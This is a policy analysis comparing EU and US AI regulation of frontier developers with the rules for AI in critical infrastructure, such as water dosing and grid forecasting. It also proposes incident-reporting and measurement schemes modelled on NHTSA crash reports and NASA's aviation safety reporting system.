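A dosing model can drift, or share a fault with dozens of others, without anyone breaking a water industry rule. AI-specific laws could fill that gap. Most of them apply to frontier developers, but the European Union's AI Act also classes some infrastructure uses as high-risk, so legislators have not overlooked infrastructure entirely.

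### Duties on frontier developers

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this risk to include harm to public health or safety that could spread through the many businesses that build on a very capable model. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

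The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, it must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

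California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, defined roughly as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

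Mengesha and colleagues describe the two state laws as narrower than the EU's because they apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. If a frontier model invented a valve sequence and an operator who followed it was badly burned, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it in California, since one injury is far below the catastrophic threshold and nobody lost control of the model.

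The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that missed a deadline would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment.

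The computing thresholds exclude almost every model that a utility might train itself. Training a small neural network with 10,000 adjustable values, using 100 passes through ten years of hourly readings, takes about 500 billion operations. The EU threshold is roughly 20 trillion times higher. Any AI duties the law imposes on such a model would have to be based on what the model controls.

### Which infrastructure uses count as high-risk

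Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI systems used as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk infrastructure uses omits food supply. It also omits freight, except where trucks depend on traffic control. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that the other sectors are included because a failure could endanger lives "at large scale" and disrupt ordinary social and economic life. A long breakdown in food distribution could do both. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive treats large-scale food production and distribution as a critical sector, so the omission is hard to justify on the AI Act's own reasoning.

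Some AI in freight and food can still be classed as high-risk by a second route, if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a train or a machine. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and changed this route for machinery. The European Commission must now write AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. A driverless pallet carrier may therefore have to meet AI requirements for how it detects people in its path, but the software that plans its deliveries probably won't.

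The amending act also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, convenience or quality control doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A vendor might sell a dosing model as a way to save chemicals. If nothing else at the plant would catch an underdose, the model's failure would endanger health, and the vendor shouldn't be able to use the exclusion. If a separate sensor would stop the supply, the vendor has a decent argument that the model isn't a safety component. This distinction is sensible because it gives vendors a reason to insist on independent safeguards. But it is hard to apply, because a vendor has to classify its product before it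 knows every plant that will buy it.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk uses, with examples in *Critical Infrastructure*. The public could comment until 23 June 2026, about two weeks before the new definition was adopted, so some of the answers may change. The last two rows of the table are judgements based on the act's text, and the others come from the draft.

| AI use | High-risk under point 2? | Reason |
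| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | Safety component in water supply |
| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Safety component in water supply |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
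| Detection of unusual data in a working power grid | Yes in one example, no in another | Depends on how directly it supports critical functions |
| Control of chlorine dosing | Unclear | Depends on whether other safeguards would catch a bad dose |
| Food inspection camera or warehouse routing | No | Sector not listed |

The two grid examples are difficult to tell apart, and a vendor could describe the same software as either one. In the first, the system detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution and shutdowns, and the Commission calls it high-risk. In the second, the system detects anomalies for an operator to check, and the Commission says it lacks a direct safety function.

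Another example is a model that forecasts grid imbalances about every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead operators, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes the model from the high-risk rules for "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm". On this reasoning, forecasts like those that went wrong in Winter Storm Elliott would also be excluded. The exclusion has some justification, because PJM's reserves and staff kept the power on, but it relies on such defences being in good condition.

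The draft also requires the organisation using the AI to be a "critical entity", which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains is one that its government has designated under the resilience directive. The same product used by an undesignated company falls outside point 2. An operator doesn't have to tell the vendor that it has been designated, but it can demand compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchase contract. Governments designate operators whose failure would cause significant disruption, so small waterworks are the most likely to fall outside the rules. They are also the least likely to have anyone who can test a model.

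### What vendors and operators must do

The duties for systems inside this narrow boundary are substantial. The vendor, or a utility that builds its own system, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The system must log its operation automatically and allow people to oversee it. The operator must assign trained staff to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

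The logging duty could matter most, because anyone investigating a failure would have the kind of record that American guidance only recommends.

Vendors of AI systems for infrastructure assess their own compliance. According to the European Union, biometric systems are the only uses in Annex III of the AI Act that currently require assessment by an outside body. Frontier developers also have no general duty to pass an outside examination before release, so neither group faces clearly stricter rules on this point.

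Both sets of duties can apply when a utility adapts a general-purpose AI system for a safety job. The utility then becomes legally responsible as the provider, and the original developer must supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing. But a developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A utility that did so anyway would have all the duties of a provider and much less help in meeting them. A company that knowingly supplies a model for a high-risk system still has to agree in writing what information and access it will provide.

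### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. They normally have 15 days from when they, or in some cases the operator, learn of the incident. The limit drops to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so on paper the act treats infrastructure failures as especially urgent.

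The threshold for reporting a disruption is much less demanding of vendors. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, quote the act's definition, under which the disruption has to be "serious and irreversible". They object that this would miss gradual loss of service caused by a drifting model. It may miss some sudden failures too:

- A dosing error forces a town to boil its water for two days, but nobody becomes seriously ill. The disruption is reversible, so the vendor probably has nothing to report.
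- The same error puts three residents in hospital. This is serious harm to health, which the vendor must report within 15 days if it finds a reasonable likelihood that the model was to blame.
- A dosing error ruins equipment that the plant can never repair, and the town loses its supply. This could qualify as irreversible, with a limit of two days.

The second case still depends on someone suspecting the model, so the duty helps more with disclosure than with attribution, although the required logs may make attribution easier.

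Another provision could remove many infrastructure reports from this system. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This saves a company from having to report the same blackout to two authorities. But if the report to the other authority doesn't have to mention AI, an official counting AI failures would miss it.

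Even the incident reports that authorities receive may not be combined into a single record. National authorities have to notify the Commission of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to combine the reports on high-risk systems with those on general-purpose models, or to publish them. Supervision is also split. When a developer builds an application on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office normally supervises both, but the amending act leaves infrastructure safety components to national authorities. This brings supervision of those components closer to the inspectors who know the plant, but separates it from the AI Office's knowledge of the model.

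### What the public can see

The EU is building a public database of high-risk AI systems, where a reporter will be able to look up software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, vendors of high-risk infrastructure systems register them at national level instead, and the article doesn't require governments to open those registers to the public. But if a vendor concludes that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk, it must register that system in the EU database, even if the system is for infrastructure. Read literally, the rule could make a low-risk infrastructure system easier to look up than a high-risk one.

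A list showing which software protects which water network would help attackers, so there is good reason to keep it secret. But the Commission could have published only the number of systems by sector and country. Those figures would be almost useless to an attacker, and they would give researchers their first official count of infrastructure AI.

The act contains two other exemptions for infrastructure. *Article 27* requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect of most Annex III systems on fundamental rights before using them, but it exempts infrastructure systems. *Article 86* gives people harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to an explanation of the AI's role, except when the system is used for infrastructure.

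These exemptions usually matter little to residents. A dosing model makes no decisions about individuals, and an explanation of a particular output would be useless to a household. The exemptions matter more when infrastructure software is used to choose between people. If a model helped decide which districts lose power during a shortage, residents who depend on electric medical equipment would have good reason to want its output explained. The rights assessment would also have required a utility to identify who could be harmed and plan for complaints, which is useful even when the harm is contaminated water rather than discrimination.

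The table compares the binding laws, and so leaves out the White House accord.

| | EU rules for frontier models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | Vendors and operators of listed safety components |
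| What they assess | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Risks of the system in its intended use |
| What they report | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| What the public can see | List of models, summaries of training data | Safety frameworks, reports on new models | Safety frameworks | Possibly nothing |
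| When duties apply | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From 2027 | From December 2027 |

### Dates and existing systems

The high-risk rules for infrastructure, shown in the last row, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, a year after those for frontier models. The amending act postponed them to 2 December 2027, which increased the gap to 28 months. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts, now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. The delay also covers AI that marks exams or screens job applicants, so it isn't specific to infrastructure.

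The same amending act moved quickly on a harm the public had seen. It banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the bans took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the act's adoption. The harm to victims is severe, and the bans were simpler to apply than a set of engineering requirements. Still, the act added a ban on a notorious kind of image generator while postponing the duties on software in waterworks.

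Many systems will not have to meet the requirements even after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the product rather than to each copy, so a vendor that first sells a dosing model in November 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those intended for private operators have no final deadline. Two neighbouring towns could therefore use the same old model under different rules if only one of them has a private water company.

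This gives vendors some reason to release products early and to avoid improving them afterwards. It is also unclear how the exemption applies to a model that the plant retrains every month, since its behaviour may change a great deal while its code stays the same. By contrast, general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, so older frontier models have a deadline that privately run infrastructure lacks.

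Exempting existing equipment is defensible because a utility can't easily replace a controller that has to run day and night, and a rushed change could be more dangerous than the old software. A long deadline would have dealt with that problem without leaving some products exempt indefinitely.

### American measures on infrastructure

American law imposes fewer requirements on infrastructure AI. As OpenMined complained, operators still seem to face no AI-specific minimum safety requirements at the federal level. President Biden's 2023 executive order, now revoked, didn't require plants to do any testing either.

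A 2026 executive order on AI concerns essential services, and Orton (2026), in *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*, discusses how it could affect their cybersecurity, funding and security standards. But Orton writes about AI as a tool for attackers, not about the AI that utilities install themselves.

Two states have gone a little further. California passed a law in 2024 that requires its emergency office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The law requires nothing of operators, and it doesn't cover the older kinds of model that forecast demand or set doses.

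Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict the private use of computers, but it also requires anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, and the law sets no test that the model must pass. The rule is weaker than the EU's, but it took effect years earlier and applies whether the AI is a safety component or an optimiser.

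In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A successful challenge to SB 53 would remove some of the few binding U.S. requirements for frontier developers, so even the rules for high-profile AI are less secure than the number of announcements might suggest.

### India's debate on telecoms

India, like most countries and unlike Europe, has no general AI law. It has more than a billion telecoms subscribers, and its operators use AI to manage traffic and detect faults. Agarwal and Nene examined India's telecommunications, cybersecurity and data protection laws and found that they focus on attacks and data breaches. If an operator's AI model slowly degrades service in one region without an attack or data breach, the operator has no specific duty to report it.

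A paper co-written by Agarwal, who works for India's Department of Telecommunications, proposes adding AI incidents to the country's existing telecoms rules. Operators would have to report high-risk failures to an existing government body, which would collect the reports in a standard format. Agarwal's job suggests some practical knowledge of what the department could manage, though the paper isn't government policy. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommended a national database of AI incidents, but not a separate AI law for now.

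The proposal has a large advantage over the EU's approach because it would catch failures that are neither deadly nor irreversible. Its weakness is its broad definition of an incident, which would include any event in which AI introduces "bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes" into an automated process. A large network could produce such events every day, and an official with 10,000 trivial reports might overlook the important one. Much would depend on which failures the government classed as high-risk.

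A water regulator could copy the idea by asking, in its ordinary report on a low chlorine reading, whether an AI system influenced the dose. Nobody would have to decide whether the model is a safety component.

### Whether the law follows public attention

Europe's list of high-risk AI uses corrects for the public's tendency to notice high-profile uses before mundane infrastructure, but the timing and openness of Europe's rules repeat that pattern. American law mostly repeats it too.

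The order in which the EU wrote its rules is the strongest evidence for correcting the claim that scrutiny reaches high-profile uses first. The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, already listed water, gas, heating, electricity and road traffic. Negotiators added the main chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. So officials drafting a broad law considered infrastructure without a disaster or a public campaign to prompt them, which counts against any theory that legislators act only on hazards voters can picture.

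Public attention seems to have mattered more afterwards. The rules for general-purpose models came later than the high-risk rules but took effect first, which resembles the finding that journalists mattered especially for the timing of the 1906 food law. But practical differences between the rules also help to explain the order. The AI Office can supervise a few developers using a code of practice, whereas the high-risk rules need working authorities in 27 countries and technical standards for very different products. The frontier rules might therefore have been finished first even if regulators had ignored public attention.

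The narrowing of the infrastructure rules fits the theory of quiet politics fairly well. The EU cites consultations with "stakeholders" as a reason for the changes, and the narrower definition of a safety component should please companies that sell optimisers. But the exclusion doesn't apply where a failure would endanger people, a limit that vendors had no obvious reason to want. So the fit with the theory isn't enough on its own to establish that business shaped the outcome.

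The best argument for treating infrastructure operators more lightly is that sector rules already impose legal duties on European water and electricity companies, whereas frontier developers had few safety duties specific to their models before these laws. That can justify fewer AI duties for a utility, but it doesn't explain why food is missing from the list or why a private operator may keep using an unassessed model indefinitely.

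In the United States, the two best-known state safety laws and the White House accord focus on prominent AI companies. Montana's provision is the main exception among the measures described here. It shows that a legislature can regulate infrastructure AI without much public demand, at least when the requirements are light.

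## What evidence would show whether the neglect is warranted

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk infrastructure AI by 16 months, and no published figure shows whether the delay will lead to deaths or do no harm. To decide where to send the next inspector, legislators need an estimate of how much harm one more inspector, test or dollar would prevent if assigned to frontier models or to infrastructure AI. Knowing which is more dangerous overall isn't enough, because the more dangerous one may not be where extra scrutiny prevents the most harm.

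### What another million dollars would prevent

Suppose, using invented numbers, that frontier models cause an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year and infrastructure AI an expected loss of 20. A government has a million dollars for testing. Spending it on frontier models would cut the larger loss by 0.01%, saving 0.1 lives a year. Spending it on infrastructure would cut the smaller loss by 2%, saving 0.4. Infrastructure is the better choice here, although its expected loss is only a fiftieth as large.

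Changing any one of the assumptions can reverse the order:

| Assumption changed | Lives saved by testing frontier models | Lives saved by testing infrastructure AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Frontier testing cuts the loss by 0.05%, not 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Frontier models cause 5,000 expected deaths, not 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Infrastructure testing cuts the loss by 0.4%, not 2% | 0.1 | 0.08 |

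Each change is fivefold, which is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters about catastrophe.

Neglect alone doesn't show that a system is worth testing. It gives some reason to expect testing to be very useful, because first tests tend to find the obvious faults. But if a relay already stops every dangerous dose, the first test of a dosing model may find only faults that could never have hurt anyone.

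Death counts vary too much by chance to supply the percentages. If separate accidents kill an average of 1,000 people a year, chance typically moves the total by about 32, which would hide a saving of 0.1 lives. If they kill an average of 20, chance typically moves the total by four or five, which would hide a saving of 0.4 lives.

A government could learn more from a trial that spent equal sums on independent tests of frontier models and of dosing models at, say, 30 plants. It would then count the faults that could have hurt someone despite the existing safeguards, and how many of those the owners repaired. If the plant tests found almost no such faults, that would be good evidence that the neglect is reasonable. The government would still have to judge how bad each fault could have been, which is hardest for frontier models.

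### A method for separating harm from exposure

A trial could estimate the share of a loss that testing removes, but the government would also need to know how large the loss is and whether it is growing. Mengesha and colleagues estimated changes in harmful chatbot conversations using a general method that separates harm from exposure.

An analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to the risk (the opportunity), a countable harm (the risk event) and a timeframe. For driverless cars, the question might be how many crashes causing injury or damage occur per million miles on American public roads in a calendar year.

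The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately, for two periods. An authoritative record is the best evidence, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then by experts' guesses at a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Otherwise, dividing harm by exposure places the case in one of four categories:

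| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The analyst gives each estimate a margin of error. A program then draws many random values within those margins and reports how often each category comes up. Changes of less than about 5% count as flat, and a draw with a flat trend is "unclassifiable".

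The categories describe direction, not size. A "mitigating" harm can still be growing in total, and a "receding" one can still be large, so the categories alone are not a sound basis for dividing a budget.

A verdict of "unclassifiable" can be useful because it identifies the missing data. Mengesha and colleagues reached this verdict on AI-aided cyberattacks against large financial companies. Recorded data breaches at such companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, but the drop was probably due to a change in which organisations contributed data. No source recorded which breaches involved AI.

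### Applying the method to chemical dosing

A suitable question for water would be how many times a year the disinfectant entering the pipes stays below the legal minimum for more than four hours, across American community water systems where a learned model sets the dose. Mengesha and colleagues don't apply their method to water, but an analyst who did would clearly lack some of the necessary numbers.

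| Number needed | What exists | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems where a model sets the dose | Surveys of AI use by businesses | Any count of models that control dosing |
| People and hours exposed | Population served by each system | Hours under the model's control |
| Episodes of low disinfectant | Reports to state regulators | Whether a model had set the dose |
| Episodes that the model caused | Plant logs, where staff keep them | A finding about the cause |
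| Episodes at similar plants without a model | The same state reports | A list of which plants have one |

Expert estimates could hardly make up for the missing data. One expert might reasonably guess that models set the dose at ten plants, and another at several thousand. Those guesses differ by more than a factor of 100, so the verdict has to be "unclassifiable".

The table also suggests a simple improvement. State regulators already hold the low readings, so a list of plants with dosing models would let them compare those plants with others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 4% of ordinary plants have an episode of low disinfectant in a year. If regulators compared 500 plants that have a model with 500 that don't, they would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would need about 6,000 plants in each group, or 500 in each for 12 years, to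 have the same chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%.

Plants that buy models may also have newer equipment and better staff, which would make the models look safer than they are. Regulators could reduce this bias by comparing each plant with its own record before the model arrived. Even then, they could learn little from a few years of data about how the models perform in a storm that comes once in 20 years.

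### What crash reports reveal about automated driving

Evidence improves quickly when a regulator demands it. On 29 June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) served 108 companies with an order to report crashes involving automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Manufacturers already had to report some deaths and injuries, but NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that those reports came quarterly, covered only cases where someone alleged a defect, and didn't identify which vehicles had automated driving. Similarly, a report of low chlorine that doesn't mention the dosing model fails to show that a model was involved.

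NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report within five days any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed but need an attentive driver. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

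The rules are stricter for automated driving systems, whose makers and operators must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing. They must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if their own vehicle hit something or was the only one involved. A company that breaks the order can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

These thresholds date from June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline partly because its own staff often didn't follow up for several days.

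Mengesha and colleagues used the reports as a test case. They estimated that crashes of automated driving systems fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.5 in 2025. The number of crashes they counted rose from 537 to 1,021, but their estimate of mileage rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million. Their program calculated a 91% probability of "mitigating".

That figure seems to be stated too confidently. Nobody had the true mileage, so the researchers scaled up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of all miles, 49% and 68%. The 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. If 68% were correct, the total mileage in 2025 would have been only about 137 million, and the rate about 7.5.

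The new thresholds also excluded many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless car. At the lower mileage, 270 unreported crashes of this kind would cancel the whole improvement. Automated driving may well have become safer per mile, but better mileage data and a constant threshold would have made it much easier to tell.

NHTSA once planned to consider requiring companies to report fleet sizes and mileage, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In May 2026, however, it declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. The agency explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order is an early-warning mechanism and isn't meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also refused to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. It still plans to turn the order into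 a permanent regulation.

The order seems to work as an early warning. NHTSA credits the Level 2 reports with informing numerous investigations. But a company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes a fatal crash in San Antonio that Ford learned of two weeks later from a social media post. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data from its cars may report more crashes because it hears about more. Similarly, a waterworks with excellent logs could look more dangerous than one that keeps none.

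The programme's future has also been uncertain. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) cites a Reuters report that one of President Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing it. If a reporting duty for such a visible technology is insecure, a similar duty for chlorine pumps would probably need a firmer legal basis than an agency's order.

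### Confidential reporting in aviation

Pilots and other aviation staff can report mistakes that never become accidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

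The Aviation Safety Reporting System started in April 1976. The FAA, which regulates aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it so that staff don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA prohibits using the reports for enforcement. A pilot who files promptly can also usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, says pilots often file for this reason. The system excludes accidents and crimes.

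NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 91,970 reports in 2016 and more than 1,485,000 since it began (NASA, 2017). It had issued over 6,350 alerts, about one for every 230 reports. At least two analysts review each report, and about 7% reach the public database, according to AOPA.

Pilots' reports of their own errors can explain why an error happened, but not how common it is. If reports of one error double, pilots may be making it twice as often or may only have become more willing to admit it. Crash reports provide a count, but often little information about the reasoning of the people involved. Infrastructure would benefit from both kinds of report.

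### What an equivalent for infrastructure would need

Regulators could add a question about AI to other reports that utilities already make, not just those on low chlorine. American electric utilities report large disturbances to the Department of Energy, and a water system must contact its state within 24 hours about a violation that could quickly make people ill. The question should cover forecasts and recommendations as well as direct control. It should accept "unknown", because otherwise a hurried operator will probably tick "no".

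If the answer is yes, the form could record the model's version, when it was last retrained, whether staff followed its advice and whether an independent safeguard acted. The 30-field record that Agarwal and Nene propose for AI incidents would cover part of this and keep the submitter's identity private. But it has no field for exposure or for how safeguards performed, and an investigator would need both to tell whether an error was harmless or only luck prevented harm.

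Plants could also report their counts of relay trips and operator overrides. A relay that fails one time in 100 prevents about 99 accidents for each one it fails to stop, so these counts would give useful statistics long before anyone was hurt. NHTSA's objection that near misses take too much work to track applies less here, because a controller can count relay trips automatically. Comparisons between plants could mislead, since one may set its relay more cautiously than another, but a rise at a single plant would be good reason to inspect its model.

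Operators who report errors need protection. A body outside the regulator could collect voluntary reports and remove names, as NASA does. The protection should cover honest mistakes by staff, but not sabotage, known faults that managers ignored, or readings that the law already requires a plant to report. Vendors' contracts shouldn't stop operators from reporting.

The final requirement is a count of deployments that records what each model does, whether it advises staff or controls equipment, and how many people depend on it. Asking suppliers first would be easier than asking every utility, and would also show how many plants share one model. Utilities would still have to report the models they built themselves.

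This count could affect how much scrutiny is warranted even before anyone reported a failure. A national inspection programme would be hard to justify if models set the chlorine dose at only 40 small plants, but even a low failure rate would deserve attention if they set it in water supplied to 100 million people.

### Costs and security

NHTSA estimates that companies spend about 19,000 hours a year, or $2.4 million in labour, complying with its order. It estimates that they file 9,574 reports a year, so each report costs roughly $250. If each of the roughly 50,000 American community water systems spent half an hour on a survey of AI use, the labour would cost about $3.2 million at NHTSA's hourly rate, though wages at small waterworks are probably lower.

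Investigations would cost much more than forms. An engineer might need several days to establish whether a model, a sensor or an operator caused a low reading, and a town with one part-time operator would need outside help. Regulators could limit full investigations to serious or repeated events. Collecting data does not itself prevent harm, so it is worth paying for only if the results could change where a government sends inspectors or money.

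The security objection is as serious here as it is for the EU's register of high-risk systems, and a regulator could likewise publish only totals. A central database would itself be a tempting target, so plant names should stay in a separate system that few people can open, and suppliers' counts can omit them.

Removing names from reports protects pilots' identities better than plants'. A single pilot is hard to pick out among 90,000 reports a year, but a report about a dosing failure during a named storm could reveal the town. NHTSA handles a similar problem by publishing the month of a crash but not the day, and by hiding part of the vehicle's identification number. It also lets companies claim confidentiality for the written account of a crash. Consumer Reports opposes this because the account helps researchers understand what happened.

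For infrastructure, some of that detail probably has to stay confidential. But other plants with the same model quickly need a warning that includes the conditions in which it failed and how to switch it off. The body that collects the reports could send them this warning directly and publish a less specific version after the supplier has fixed the fault.
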